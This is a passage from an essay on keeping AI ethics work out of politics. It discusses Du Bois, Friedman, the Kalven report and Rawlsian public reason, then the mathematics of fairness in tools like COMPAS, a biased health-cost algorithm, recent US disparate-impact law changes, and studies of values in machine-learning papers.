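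Du Bois's first argument is about trust. Researchers had so often tied their studies to some scheme, such as deporting black Americans to Africa, that Southerners of both races would suspect a new study of serving one too. People who suspect this will not cooperate with the research or vote for policies based on it. Scientists therefore have to pursue only the truth, and the public has to be able to see that they do. They must not demand more evidence for a claim because they fear what others will do with it. Du Bois applied this rule to his allies too. He sympathised with black historians who answered racist accounts of the Civil War and its aftermath, but still criticised their work as partisan.

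Du Bois's second argument is that democracies make good decisions by pooling the experience of many people. He supported votes for women on the grounds that "no man can know women's wants as well as women themselves". A scientist who slants a finding because of its likely consequences replaces all that experience with one person's guess. The developers of the fraud system could follow this advice by publishing the table of thresholds and letting claimants, taxpayers and officials argue about it. The advice resembles Jeffrey's reply to Rudner, except that Du Bois based it on a theory of democracy.

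The trust argument assumes that the public distrusts researchers who have other motives, and Bright says that neither Du Bois nor later writers have given adequate evidence for this. He also thinks Du Bois was wrong to believe that such researchers generally do worse work. The philosopher Helen Longino argues that a scientific community with varied values tests its assumptions more thoroughly. Philip Kitcher, another philosopher, shares the worry about trust but proposes instead that panels of citizens, similar to juries, help govern research. If he is right, researchers might earn trust by letting the public choose the values that guide their work, rather than by trying to work without values.

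Du Bois later had regrets about the ideal. He found that some problems could not wait for a proper study, and compared himself to an engineer who has to build a bridge across a stream before testing the materials. Anyone in that position has to weigh the consequences of being wrong, as Rudner said. People who review AI products are often in it, because they have to decide by the launch date, before the evidence is available.

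Bright replies on Du Bois's behalf, much as Weber did, that scientists who cannot avoid every value judgement can still avoid those they can pass on to the public. This is sound advice where the public can use what it receives. Du Bois's readers could probably use a table with three thresholds, but most would have to rely on someone else's summary of a technical appendix of several hundred pages. Heather Douglas, who studied the dioxin research, thinks that scientists are best qualified to judge the consequences of scientific error, whereas Du Bois trusted wise outsiders or the public.

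### Who may decide for the public?

According to the argument from legitimacy, contested public questions belong to citizens and their representatives, so a specialist hired by a firm has no right to settle them, even if the specialist's answer is correct. When citizens disagree about what counts as discrimination, they can settle the matter for the time being by electing legislators, whom they can remove, and by taking disputes to courts, which have to give reasons. An ethics team would face the objection that nobody elected it even if it had excellent judgement and everyone trusted it.

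Sætra and Fosch-Villaronga (2021), in *Research in AI has Implications for Society*, apply a version of this argument to AI. They want scientists to produce knowledge, ethicists to evaluate its implications, and politicians to decide what limits to set on research and how people may use the results. They compare this to the separation of powers, in which each branch specialises and restrains the others. If the three roles merge, they expect politicised science, ethics that bends to corporate interests, and governments that regulate too little because they trust industry to regulate itself. They accept that the roles will always overlap somewhat.

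This arrangement does not require ethicists to suppress their political opinions. They can say that a product is unjust, as strongly as they like, so long as someone else makes the final decision.

Experts may continue to make political decisions in the part of the work that everybody has agreed to call science. *Technocratic legitimacy and the value-free ideal* (2023) describes how American regulators separated risk assessment, which they treated as science, from risk management, which they treated as politics. The value-free ideal helped supporters of government by experts present much of it as non-political. An ethics team could unintentionally do the same if it called its choice of harms "analysis" and left executives to pick from what remained.

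The argument from legitimacy also counts against the executives, because voters didn't choose them either. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) argues that private firms use algorithms to exercise power over the public, and that the public must recognize this power as justified authority, which usefulness alone does not ensure. Suppose one executive picks the second interview list out of egalitarian conviction and another picks the first because they dislike quotas. Both have decided a public question for thousands of applicants on their own authority.

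Executives have authority inside the firm because the owners' representatives appointed them and can dismiss them. That authority is a reason for employees to follow their decisions, but not for applicants to regard those decisions as fair. The argument from legitimacy therefore supports leaving value choices to law or the public much better than it supports leaving them to company leadership.

But law and the public may not supply an answer. Where a legislature has not chosen a measure of fairness, a firm could consult people directly. *Positive Alignment* (2026) describes projects that use public deliberation to help write a model's constitution, the principles its developers train it to follow, so that its content does not depend on a few engineers' judgement. The firm still has to decide whom to consult and what to do with the results. Elections also leave people out. Southern states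 were taking the vote away from black citizens when Du Bois wrote his 1898 essay, and today people in one country use AI systems governed by another country's laws.

### Friedman and other people's money

In *A Friedman doctrine*, the American economist Milton Friedman (1970) argued that an executive's authority comes from the company's owners, so the executive should run the company as they wish. That usually means making as much money as possible within society's basic rules. Suppose the executive spends more on reducing pollution than the law requires or the company's interests justify. The executive has then spent the shareholders' money if profits fall, the customers' if prices rise, or the employees' if wages fall. In effect, the executive has imposed a tax and decided how to spend it. Friedman argued that these are jobs for a government, which citizens control through elections, legislatures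 and courts.

One of Friedman's examples resembles the second interview list. A company hires long-term unemployed people instead of better qualified workers to reduce poverty, at a cost to its profits. Friedman anticipates the reply that some problems are too urgent to wait for politics. He answers that people who say this have failed to persuade a majority and are trying to get what they want undemocratically. He also doubts they would succeed, since skill at running a company does not make someone an expert on inflation or poverty.

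People who quote this argument against ethics teams sometimes overlook its limits. It applies to executives who pursue their own political aims as much as to their staff. It does not apply to sole proprietors, who spend their own money, or to organisations founded for a purpose other than profit, such as hospitals. It also permits ethics work that pays for itself, such as correcting bias in a hiring product that customers would otherwise abandon.

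The most important limit is in the phrase "basic rules of the society", by which Friedman meant both law and "ethical custom". He did not say what ethical custom includes. *Duties and Stakeholder Theory*, a textbook chapter, points out that once companies have to behave ethically, much of the dispute between Friedman and his critics is about what ethics requires.

A defender of separation could read the phrase narrowly, so that it covers only what nearly everyone in a society condemns. An ethics team could then block a chatbot that encourages children to hurt themselves, but would not intervene in the choice between interview lists. ACL Rolling Review's test is similar, since it looks for harm outside a field's current norms. But technologies only a few years old have little settled custom, and old customs can be bad. For decades, many American employers legally refused to hire black workers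 for skilled jobs, and local custom supported them. On the narrow reading, a manager who broke with that custom at some cost to profits would have been misusing the owners' money.

In *Companies Should Maximize Shareholder Welfare Not Market Value* (2017), the economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales accept that managers should serve shareholders but deny that shareholders care only about money. They point out that many people pay extra for electric cars or fair-trade coffee, and so may want the companies they own to make similar choices. Friedman's followers can reply that companies should make the money and let shareholders give it away. Hart and Zingales agree about charity, since a shareholder can donate as easily as the company can, but disagree when the company does harm in making its profit. If Walmart sells high-capacity magazines of the kind used in mass killings, its shareholders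 may achieve less by giving their profits to gun-control campaigns than the company would by not selling the magazines.

Their model shows when a shareholder would give up profit. Let π_dirty be the profit from a harmful policy, π_clean the profit from a harmless one, and d the damage that the harmful policy does to other people. Let λ, a number from 0 to 1, be the weight the shareholder gives to the good of society. The shareholder votes for the harmless policy if

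λ × d > π_dirty − π_clean.

Suppose a harmful policy earns $100 million and does $30 million of damage, while a harmless one earns $90 million. A shareholder with a λ of 0.5 counts the damage as $15 million, which is more than the $10 million in lost profit, and so votes for the harmless policy. One with a λ of 0.2 counts it as $6 million and votes for the harmful one. The size of the shareholding doesn't affect the vote, because in the model people feel responsible for the damage in proportion to what they own. Hart and Zingales propose that companies let shareholders vote on such policies, which could give an ethics team the mandate that Friedman thought it lacked.

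Votes of this kind work best when people agree on what the damage is. In the hiring case, some would count the lower interview rate in group B as damage, and others would count the ten displaced applicants from group A. Leo Strine, a former chief justice of Delaware, observes in *Good Corporate Citizenship We Can All Get Behind* (2023) that shareholders have diverse political beliefs and share only the wish for a solid return. A majority could still spend the minority's money on a cause the minority rejects, which was Friedman's complaint about activist shareholders. Since votes go with shares, people who own none, including most of the applicants, would have no say.

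### The Kalven report and the freedom to dissent

Institutional neutrality is an organisation's policy of taking no position on public controversies outside its own mission. Its best-known defence comes from the University of Chicago, where a committee chaired by the law professor Harry Kalven Jr. considered the university's political role during the Vietnam War. The *Kalven Report* (1967) calls the university "the home and sponsor of critics" but not itself the critic. The committee argued that a university cannot adopt a collective view without censuring the members who disagree, and that it needs their dissent to do its work. It therefore paired neutrality with the fullest freedom for professors and students to take part in politics as individuals.

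The committee allowed two exceptions. The university should defend itself when society threatens free inquiry. It may also need to consider the consequences when its conduct as an owner, an investor or a member of other organisations seems incompatible with paramount social values. George Stigler, an economist on the committee, rejected the second. He thought the university should conduct its business honourably but never use that business to promote moral or political values.

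The second exception matters because an institution cannot always avoid acting. Jamie Kalven, the chairman's son, says that some forty years later students wanted the university to sell its investments in companies that did business in Sudan, to press the Sudanese government to end the genocide in Darfur. The report provided the framework for that debate. A university can decline to comment on Sudan, but it must either keep or sell its shares in such companies.

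An AI company can stay silent about immigration policy, but it has to make choices about every product it builds. If it sells a fraud-detection system, for example, it has to set a threshold for flagging claims. A neutrality policy modelled on the University of Chicago's would therefore cover the company's public statements but very little of what its ethics team reviews.

In *Kalven For Corporations*, the Chicago law professors Casey and Ginsburg (2024) argue that many companies would benefit from a policy of political neutrality. A company that has already committed to silence can point to that policy when people ask what its silence means. Disney had no such policy in 2022, when its chief executive first stayed silent about a Florida law restricting what schools could teach about sexual orientation, then explained the silence, then opposed the law. He angered employees and started a long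 feud with the state's governor. But Casey and Ginsburg concede that universities' main reason for neutrality, protecting internal dissent, may not apply to companies, since a mining or logistics company does not obviously depend on such dissent. They make an exception for research firms and firms that pride themselves on innovation, and a company that develops AI is arguably both.

Chicago's policy restrains the institution so that its members can speak freely, whereas a workplace rule against politics restrains the members themselves. When the cryptocurrency company Coinbase told its employees in 2020 to leave political causes outside work, it may have had good reasons, such as avoiding distraction, but the committee's argument about protecting dissent did not support the rule. The National Basketball Association came closer to the Chicago model in 2019, after a team official supported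 protesters in Hong Kong and Chinese sponsors suspended their deals. The commissioner took no side and said the league would not regulate what players, employees and team owners said. But the next year the league took a strong position on the killing of George Floyd, and Casey and Ginsburg warn that when an institution speaks on one issue, people read meaning into its silence on another.

An AI company that adopted the whole Chicago policy would let its ethics researchers publish criticism of its products under their own names, while stating that the company took no position. That would keep the staff's politics separate from the company's without asking them to keep quiet.

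### Reasons that opponents could accept

Public reason is a way to make contested decisions without staying silent. Rawls thought that free people who reason carefully will still arrive at different religions and moral outlooks, because the evidence is complex and they weigh it differently. As *Artificial Persons* (2026) explains, he held that citizens who make binding laws for one another should justify the fundamental ones without relying on any single outlook. Citizens can still agree for different reasons: a Christian may oppose torture because human life is sacred, and an atheist because suffering is bad. Rawls called this kind of agreement an overlapping consensus.

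Keeping political opinions out of AI ethics restricts the reasons people can give without restricting the conclusions they can reach. A reviewer could argue for equal interview rates by saying that people deserve a fair chance to compete, but not by saying that her church or party favours equal rates.

In *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020), Iason Gabriel, a philosopher at Google DeepMind, applies the idea to AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems act in line with human intentions and values. He argues that even someone who had discovered the true moral theory could not convince everyone else of it by evidence and reason. Building that theory into a powerful technology would impose it on people who reject it, and could lead to domination. He concludes that developers should look for a fair way to choose principles when people will go on disagreeing, and he considers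 three.

One approach is to find principles that people already share. Human rights have support in African, Islamic, Western and Confucian traditions, but Gabriel sees a trade-off. Rights against violence and interference are widely accepted but leave many decisions open, while rights to goods such as health care give developers more guidance but have less support. He also thinks it may be premature to call the overlap between published AI principles a consensus. People who endorse "fairness" disagree about whether it covers outcomes as well as procedures, companies wrote the largest share of the documents, and some regions, including Africa and Central Asia, had little part in them.

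The second is Rawls's veil of ignorance, behind which people choose principles without knowing their own beliefs or place in society. Gabriel expects they would agree on safety and probably on some human control, and perhaps on principles that favour the worst off. But the veil does not settle the hiring case, because it removes self-interest without removing disagreement about fairness. With 80 interviews for 200 applicants, someone who does not know which group they belong to has a 40% chance of an interview under either list. A person who wants to protect the worse-placed group will choose the second list, which raises that group's interview rate from 30% to 40%. Someone who wants to reward good work will choose the first, because it interviews all 80 people who would earn good ratings, while the second interviews only 70 of them.

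The third is to combine people's views by voting or a similar method. Gabriel notes that, since the economist Kenneth Arrow's work, theorists have proved that every rule for turning individual rankings into a consistent collective one violates some seemingly mild condition. Someone therefore has to choose which condition to give up.

Public reason requires agreement only from reasonable people, so this argument depends on who counts as reasonable. Someone who wants to exclude group B from employment refuses to treat others as equals, so a follower of Rawls can discount that person's objection. It is less clear how to treat someone who believes that no machine should ever rank human beings. If the ethics team calls this person unreasonable, it has decided the question before anyone has argued about it. If it lets every sincere objection veto a principle, it will have to reject almost all of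 them.

The difficulty grows with the number of people affected. Rawls's theory was for the citizens of a democracy, who already share some political ideas. Gabriel wants principles with global support, partly because some societies endorse oppressive practices and controlling a territory does not by itself give a government the right to decide how people use AI. But a wider public includes more people who reject liberal premises, so developers would have to accept fewer principles or exclude more objectors.

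*AI Pluralism and the Worlds It Misses* (2026) accepts that developers must limit which views they accommodate, and calls for public procedures to set those limits, record dissent and allow revision. *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* (2026) also argues for keeping conflicts of value visible. These proposals would stop an ethics team from quietly deciding whose objections to ignore. They also bring public reason close to the more moderate forms of the inseparability view, since under both, people should state their value judgements and let others contest them. The main remaining disagreement is about which reasons people may give. Green would let data scientists argue from a vision of social justice that many citizens reject, while a strict follower of Rawls would ask them to find other grounds.

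### Employees who refuse

Each version of the separation view asks some people to help carry out decisions they did not make and may think are wrong. Suppose an analyst believes the fraud system will frighten sick people into giving up benefits they need. Weber would have the analyst prepare the table of thresholds and leave the choice to the minister. The analyst may object that even a neutral table helps the minister do wrong, and that people are responsible for what they knowingly help others do.

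Friedman accepted that an executive is also a person with a conscience, who may refuse to work for particular companies or leave a job. An executive who does so gives up their own time and energy and does not spend the owners' money. By the same reasoning, an analyst who asks to leave the project only withholds their own work, but one who stays and secretly sets the threshold at 0.8, so that the system flags nobody, takes the decision away from the minister.

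The right to resign protects people unequally, because an employee with savings can use it more easily than one whose visa depends on the job. Medicine lets some staff refuse a task without resigning. Britain's Abortion Act of 1967 excuses staff with a conscientious objection from taking part in abortions, except where treatment is necessary to save the woman's life or prevent grave permanent injury. Other staff can treat the patient. AT&T similarly gave the work of the two data scientists in Green's example to colleagues. People who hold any version of the separation view can accept such arrangements, because the objectors do not decide the contested question for everyone else.

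Refusal is harder to accommodate when nobody else can do the work, or when most of a team refuses together. The employees then have something close to a veto. The company can't object that they are unelected, because its executives are too, so it has to argue that the employees agreed to do the job. The strength of that argument depends on what they knew when they agreed. For example, an engineer who joined to build a translation tool did not clearly agree to help screen asylum claims with it.

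People acting on conscience can also take opposite political positions. One engineer may refuse to work on the first interview list because it perpetuates inequality, and another may refuse to work on the second because it discriminates against the ten applicants who lose their places. If a company excused only one of them, it would be taking a side in the dispute it had told its ethics team to stay out of.

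## What the mathematics of fairness settles and what it leaves to judgement

The engineers who object to one interview list or the other apply different standards of fairness. In 2016 and 2017 several researchers proved that, except in special cases, no system can meet certain popular standards at the same time. Their work grew out of a public dispute about software that American courts use to predict crime.

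### The dispute over COMPAS

COMPAS is a commercial tool that scores defendants from 1 to 10 on how likely they are to reoffend. The company Northpointe developed it, and courts in many parts of the United States have used it in decisions about pretrial release, sentencing and parole. The score draws on a questionnaire that asks about prior arrests, employment, housing, drug use and crime among the defendant's friends and family, but not about race.

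In 2016 ProPublica, an investigative news organisation, compared the COMPAS scores of defendants in Broward County, Florida, with their later criminal records, counting scores above 4 as high risk. Among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS had rated black people high risk nearly twice as often as white people. Among those who reoffended, it had rated black people low risk about half as often as white people. ProPublica also reported that black defendants were 45% more likely to get a higher score than white defendants of the same age and sex with similar criminal histories and later offences. It concluded that the tool was biased against black people.

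Northpointe replied that a high-risk rating was about equally reliable for both races, since similar shares of the black and white defendants who received one went on to reoffend. Both sides had their figures broadly right, but they used different standards of fairness. ProPublica looked at the defendants who did not reoffend and compared how often COMPAS had flagged those of each race, a standard called equal error rates. Northpointe's standard, equal predictive value, compares how often the flagged defendants of each race reoffended.

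### Why the two standards conflict

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that no tool could have satisfied both sides in Broward County unless it made far fewer mistakes. Her proof uses four quantities, each measured within one group:

- *p* is the base rate, the share of the group who reoffend.
- *PPV*, the positive predictive value, is the share of people rated high risk who reoffend.
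- *FNR*, the false negative rate, is the share of reoffenders whom the tool rates low risk.
- *FPR*, the false positive rate, is the share of non-reoffenders whom the tool rates high risk.

In a group of N people, pN reoffend and (1 − p)N do not. The tool rates a share 1 − FNR of the reoffenders as high risk, which gives pN × (1 − FNR) correct high-risk ratings. Correct ratings make up a share PPV of all high-risk ratings and mistaken ones make up the remaining 1 − PPV, so there are (1 − PPV)/PPV mistaken ratings for every correct one. Multiplying these gives the number of non-reoffenders rated high risk. Dividing that by (1 − p)N, the number of non-reoffenders, gives

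FPR = [p/(1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV)/PPV] × (1 − FNR).

This equation follows from the definitions of its terms, so it holds for a judge's hunches as much as for software. If two groups have the same PPV and the same FNR, the second and third factors are the same for both, so their false positive rates must differ whenever their base rates do.

Suppose that half of one group of 3,000 defendants and 30% of another group of 3,000 reoffend. In each group, 60% of the defendants a tool flags as likely to reoffend do so (a PPV of 0.6), and the tool misses 30% of those who reoffend (an FNR of 0.3).

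| | Base rate 0.5 | Base rate 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffenders | 1,500 | 900 |
| Reoffenders rated high risk | 1,050 | 630 |
| Everyone rated high risk | 1,750 | 1,050 |
| Non-reoffenders rated high risk | 700 | 420 |
| All non-reoffenders | 1,500 | 2,100 |
| False positive rate | 47% | 20% |

A high-risk rating is right 60% of the time in both groups, but a person who will not reoffend is more than twice as likely to get one in the group with the higher base rate. The developers could move this imbalance elsewhere. For example, they could cut that group's false positive rate to 20% and keep its PPV at 0.6, but the tool would then miss 70% of that group's reoffenders, compared with 30% in the other group.

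In the data Chouldechova used, 51% of black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended. These rates are rough, partly because ProPublica made an important error in processing the data, which Barenstein (2019) found in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*. They also leave out anyone who reoffended without being caught. But the identity holds for any rates, and the conflict remains as long as the rates differ. Some critics thought ProPublica should have counted only scores above 7 as high risk, but Chouldechova found that the error rates were still unequal at that cutoff.

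The conflict disappears if the base rates are equal, since one tool can then have the same PPV, FNR and FPR in both groups. It also disappears if the tool never flags a non-reoffender, because PPV is then 1 and the false positive rate is zero for everyone. Perfect prediction is the most obvious case of this. (A tool that flags nobody also escapes, but has no use.)

Jon Kleinberg and two colleagues proved a similar result for numerical scores in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016). Scores are calibrated if, for example, 40% of the people in each group who score 0.4 reoffend. Calibrated scores can have equal averages across the two groups, both among reoffenders and among non-reoffenders, only if the groups reoffend at the same rate or prediction is perfect.

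Some conflicts remain even when prediction is perfect. In the hiring example, interviewing the 80 people who would earn good ratings satisfies both ProPublica's standard and Northpointe's, but not statistical parity, which requires equal selection rates. Chouldechova thinks statistical parity is hard to justify for predicting crime but well suited to employment and admissions.

### What the proof leaves open

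When base rates differ between groups and a tool produces both false positives and false negatives, it cannot have both equal predictive value and equal error rates across those groups. Somebody has to choose which inequality to accept, or accept some of each. The proof does not show which choice is just, and Chouldechova herself calls fairness "a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one".

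A judge has reason to want equal predictive value, because otherwise the same rating would be less reliable for one group and the judge ought to give it less weight for that group. A defendant who will not reoffend has more reason to care about false positives. Chouldechova models a simple policy in which people rated high risk get a longer penalty. If the penalty is one year longer, non-reoffenders in the table's higher-base-rate group serve an average of 5.6 extra months, and those in the other group serve 2.4. If a high-risk rating instead leads to help, such as a place in a drug treatment programme, the people with the strongest complaint are reoffenders whom the tool rated low risk. The better standard may therefore depend on what officials do with the score.

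The usual way to equalise error rates is to set a higher cutoff for the group with the higher base rate. A court may then release one defendant and detain another with the same estimated risk because they belong to different groups. Some people regard this as racial discrimination, and others as a fair way to share the burden of the tool's mistakes. The choice of whether to equalise error rates affects who goes to jail by mistake, so it is political in the broad sense.

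The proof also does not settle who should choose the standard. A legislature could write one into law, or a county could require one when it buys the software. If neither does, the developer's choice stands by default. An analyst who follows Weber's advice can show officials what they would give up under each standard, but cannot report one measure as "the fairness result" and claim to have left values out.

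### Are these measures requirements of fairness?

In *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, the philosopher Brian Hedden draws a different lesson from the proofs. If no system can satisfy all the measures, perhaps fairness does not require all of them. He tests eleven measures on an example that leaves no room for bias. Each person receives a random coin, labelled with its true chance of landing heads, and is then assigned at random to one of two rooms. The predictor ignores the room. It gives each person the number on their coin as a score and predicts heads if that score is above 0.5.

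Room A has 12 people with coins labelled 0.75 and 8 with coins labelled 0.125. Room B has 10 people with coins labelled 0.6 and 10 with coins labelled 0.4. If the coins land heads at the labelled rates, 10 of the 20 people in each room get heads, so the base rates are equal, but the results differ.

| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| False positive rate | 30% | 40% |
| False negative rate | 10% | 40% |
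| Predictions of heads that come true | 75% | 60% |

The predictor fails both ProPublica's standard and Northpointe's, although it treats everyone alike and no other method could be expected to do better. It makes more mistakes in room B because the coins there are closer to even and so harder to predict. Of the eleven measures, the predictor meets only calibration, which COMPAS also approximately met.

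Hedden's example is a good reason to reject the claim that a fair system must always have equal error rates, but it does not show that COMPAS is fair. Hedden accepts that unequal error rates can be evidence of a problem, such as a system relying on race or a stand-in for it. He also doubts that calibration is enough for fairness. A tool that scored everyone at their group's base rate, say 0.5 in one group and 0.3 in another, would be perfectly calibrated, yet it would ignore all differences between people in the same group. Sharad Goel, who studies algorithms in criminal justice, argues similarly in a talk announced in *Measuring Fraud and Fairness* that calibration does little to guarantee equitable decisions, and that insisting on equal error rates can harm the groups it is meant to protect.

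Other critics reject the comparison with coins. *People are not coins* (Hertweck, 2023), which summarises a paper Hertweck wrote with three colleagues, argues that morally different kinds of prediction need different fairness constraints. One difference is that the coins in Hedden's example are labelled with their true chances and handed out at random, whereas COMPAS has to estimate a person's risk from facts such as housing and employment, which past discrimination may have influenced. Hedden grants that race is unlike room membership in this way, but he needs only one fair case that violates a measure to show that fairness does not require that measure.

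Hedden also separates predictions from the decisions based on them. If a fair score leads to an unjust result, he says, the best remedy may be to use different cutoffs for different groups, reform criminal justice, change the tax code or pay reparations. His argument removes some value judgements from the design of the score, but the remedies he lists are more openly political than the choice of any error rate.

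### Choosing what to predict

A score is calibrated for a particular outcome, which somebody has to choose. In 2019 *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, by Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, examined software that American health systems used to find patients with complex needs and offer them extra help, such as dedicated nurses and more appointments. The study used data on 6,079 black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital, which automatically identified patients for its programme if they scored above the 97th percentile.

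At that cutoff, black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and white patients had 3.8. The software did not use race. It predicted how much each patient would cost over the next year, and it was well calibrated for cost. At the median score, black patients cost $5,147 and white patients $4,995. But black patients cost $1,801 a year less than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Obermeyer and colleagues attribute the gap to barriers such as poverty and transport, and to distrust of doctors or bias among them. A black patient therefore had to be sicker than a white patient to get the same score. When the researchers simulated replacing healthier white patients above the cutoff with sicker black patients below it until the two groups were equally ill at the cutoff, the black share of those selected rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

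Part of the problem was a measurement error. The software was supposed to identify need, but spending is a poor measure of need for people who have trouble getting care. People can recognize this error whatever their views on racial justice.

Choosing what to predict also involves a value judgement. Obermeyer and colleagues call the decision to predict costs reasonable because the programme also aimed to reduce them. A hospital that mainly wants to save money, one that wants to prevent emergencies and one that wants to help the sickest patients should each predict something different. When the researchers trained new models on the hospital's data, black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group if the model predicted total cost, and 26.7% if it predicted active chronic conditions. Each model was reasonably good at predicting the other's outcome, so accuracy gave little reason to prefer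 one. Even a hospital that cares only about health has to define it, since a simple count of conditions gives arthritis the same weight as heart failure.

An ethics team could ask the people who run a programme what they want it to achieve, and then test whether the predicted outcome matches that aim for every group. The team needs no political opinion to run the test, but the people who set the aim have to decide whose needs come first.

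### Unequal outcomes in American law

In the United States, the choice between these standards has become part of a partisan dispute over discrimination law. Federal law recognises two kinds of discrimination at work. *Disparate treatment* occurs when an employer intentionally treats someone worse because of race, sex or another protected characteristic. *Disparate impact* occurs when a rule that looks neutral disadvantages one group more than others, and it can be illegal even if nobody intended it.

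The Supreme Court first recognised disparate impact in *Griggs v. Duke Power* in 1971. Greenberg Traurig's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Regarding Disparate-Impact Liability* recounts that Congress added it in 1991 to Title VII, the part of the Civil Rights Act that covers employment. George H. W. Bush, a Republican, signed the change. A worker who sues for disparate impact must identify a practice that causes unequal outcomes. The employer can defend the practice as job-related and consistent with business necessity, but may still lose if the worker identifies a less discriminatory alternative.

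The law thus gives weight to both equal selection rates and accurate prediction. In the hiring example, applicants could bring a claim because the firm interviews 50% of one group and 30% of the other. The firm could answer that its system predicts good ratings perfectly, and the applicants could reply that prejudiced managers gave those ratings. If the firm instead reserved 40 interviews for each group, the ten applicants who lost interviews as a result could sue for disparate treatment.

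Opponents of disparate-impact liability think it pushes employers towards quotas. The law professor Gail Heriot argues in *Title VII Disparate Impact Liability Makes Almost Everything Presumptively Illegal* that almost every job qualification has an unequal effect on some group, so employers are nearly always under suspicion. Supporters reply that the doctrine catches unjustified barriers that nobody would admit to creating on purpose. The hospital software is a good example, although a different law would apply to it. The software did not use race, and nothing suggests that anyone meant to disadvantage black patients.

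On 23 April 2025 President Trump signed an executive order to end disparate-impact liability "in all contexts to the maximum degree possible". According to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Landmark Order to Restore Equality of Opportunity* (2025), the order tells all agencies to give low priority to enforcing this liability. It also tells the attorney general to repeal or amend the relevant rules under Title VI, which covers programmes that receive federal money. The order's stated aim is to treat people as individuals and guarantee equal opportunity rather than equal outcomes. The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights' *Trump's Executive Order* calls the order a fundamental misunderstanding of the law.

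The agencies have since done much of what the order called for. Between December 2025 and July 2026, the departments of Justice, the Interior, Transportation, Agriculture and Labor removed disparate impact from their Title VI rules. On 9 June 2026, the Justice Department issued an opinion that the guidelines of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, were unconstitutional because they pressured employers to discriminate by race. Under its interpretation, an employer only has to show that a hiring test is reasonable, is useful or serves a valid business purpose. On 30 June, the EEOC withdrew two guidance documents that were nearly 40 years old, and former leaders of the agency called the opinion a risk to employers, according to Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance* (2026). In October, the EEOC also voted to rescind its 2012 guidance on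 screening applicants with criminal records (Colvin, *EEOC votes to rescind Obama-era conviction and arrest record guidance*, 2026).

Title VII remains in force because only Congress can change it, and the Justice Department's opinion does not bind the courts, as the National Law Review's *Federal Enforcement of Disparate Impact Is Receding* (2026) explains. Workers can still bring their own disparate-impact claims under Title VII, but individuals cannot bring them under Title VI, so the agencies' new rules matter more there. Many states and cities have their own discrimination laws, and several intend to keep applying disparate-impact analysis or to strengthen it. Federal agencies still expect recipients of federal money to keep data on race, which the agencies may now use as evidence of intentional discrimination.

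Colorado has moved the other way. Its 2024 AI Act would have required developers and users of high-risk systems to take care to avoid algorithmic discrimination, but it drew a federal lawsuit and heavy criticism from industry. On 14 May 2026 the state's Democratic governor, Jared Polis, signed a replacement that drops this duty and takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026). Positions on such laws therefore do not always follow party lines.

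These changes make it harder for an ethics team to stay out of politics by using the law as its standard. Ten years ago, checking a hiring system for unequal selection rates would have looked like routine legal compliance. Now a team that checks is following an approach the administration condemns, while a team that stops is following the administration's lead and leaving the company exposed to private and state claims.

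The Supreme Court may soon change the law again. *Supreme Court to hear case on race in middle school admissions* (Balingit, 2026) reports that on 19 October 2026 the Court agreed to hear a challenge to admissions at four selective middle schools in Montgomery County, Maryland. After the school district began to consider poverty at applicants' schools, the share of Asian American students admitted fell. A group of parents says the policy, though neutral on its face, was designed to have this effect. Lower courts dismissed the case because Asian American students were not underrepresented compared with the applicant pool, but the parents argue that this comparison is not enough. The justices will consider whether people who allege intentional discrimination through a neutral policy must show that it harmed their group disproportionately. If they must, the courts will need a baseline for measuring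 the harm. Comparison with the applicant pool suggests that the policy did not harm Asian American students disproportionately, while comparison with earlier admissions suggests that it did.

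## Studies of the field's papers, codes and company ethics teams

People who write research papers, ethics guidelines and product reviews make choices similar to a judge's choice of baseline, but they usually don't have to publish their reasons as judges do. Several teams of researchers have read these texts, or interviewed people who do ethics work in companies, to find out which choices people make.

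A researcher who argues for one of the two interview lists in the hiring example takes a position openly. A researcher who describes both lists and leaves the choice to the firm avoids taking a position, as Weber would advise. But a researcher might also rank hiring systems by how well they predict managers' ratings, without mentioning that anyone could prefer another standard. That researcher takes a position without stating it, which neither side of the dispute recommends.

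### What influential machine-learning papers value

*The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research* (Birhane, Kalluri and colleagues, 2021) examined the 100 most cited papers from NeurIPS and ICML, another large machine-learning conference, for 2008, 2009, 2018 and 2019. These were technical papers, whose authors mostly did not set out to do ethics. Six researchers read each paper's abstract, introduction, discussion and conclusion, and labelled more than 3,500 sentences with the values they expressed, where a value is any property that the paper's authors treat as desirable in machine-learning research. The team started with seven ethical principles and user rights from earlier literature, added other values as they read, and identified 59 in all.

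Performance came up in 96% of the papers, the ability to generalise to new data in 89% and efficiency in 84%. No paper mentioned justice, autonomy or respect for persons. In 68% of the papers, the authors named no social need their work would serve, and they made a rigorous case for such a link in only 4%. One paper discussed possible harms, and another mentioned them in passing.

To check the labels, pairs of researchers both labelled 40% of the papers. They agreed 87% of the time, but two people who each applied a label at random to 10% of sentences would agree on 82% of them, mostly because both had left it off. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.45 for the values, where 0 is what chance would produce and 1 is perfect agreement. It was 0.79 for whether a paper discussed harms, so the finding that almost no papers did is one of the more secure.

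Birhane and colleagues also argue that the leading values, as authors usually define them, help to concentrate power. They observe that authors usually praise efficiency for allowing larger models, and rarely for letting people manage with few resources. Authors also measure performance as average correctness, counting every case equally. Suppose a test covers 900 people from one group and 100 from another. A system that is right about 99% of the larger group and 59% of the smaller one scores 95% overall, beating a system that is right about 94% of both. An author who reports the 95% as progress has taken a position on whose errors matter, probably without noticing. Birhane and colleagues found no discussion of this choice in the 100 papers.

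Their conclusion about power is less secure than their counts. A cheaper training method helps a large company build a bigger model, but it may also let a small university build a model it otherwise couldn't. Some papers may not mention harms because their authors think other people should assess them, which is close to the separation view, and others may only cover what reviewers asked for. NeurIPS began to require statements about broader impact in 2020, just after the newest papers in the sample.

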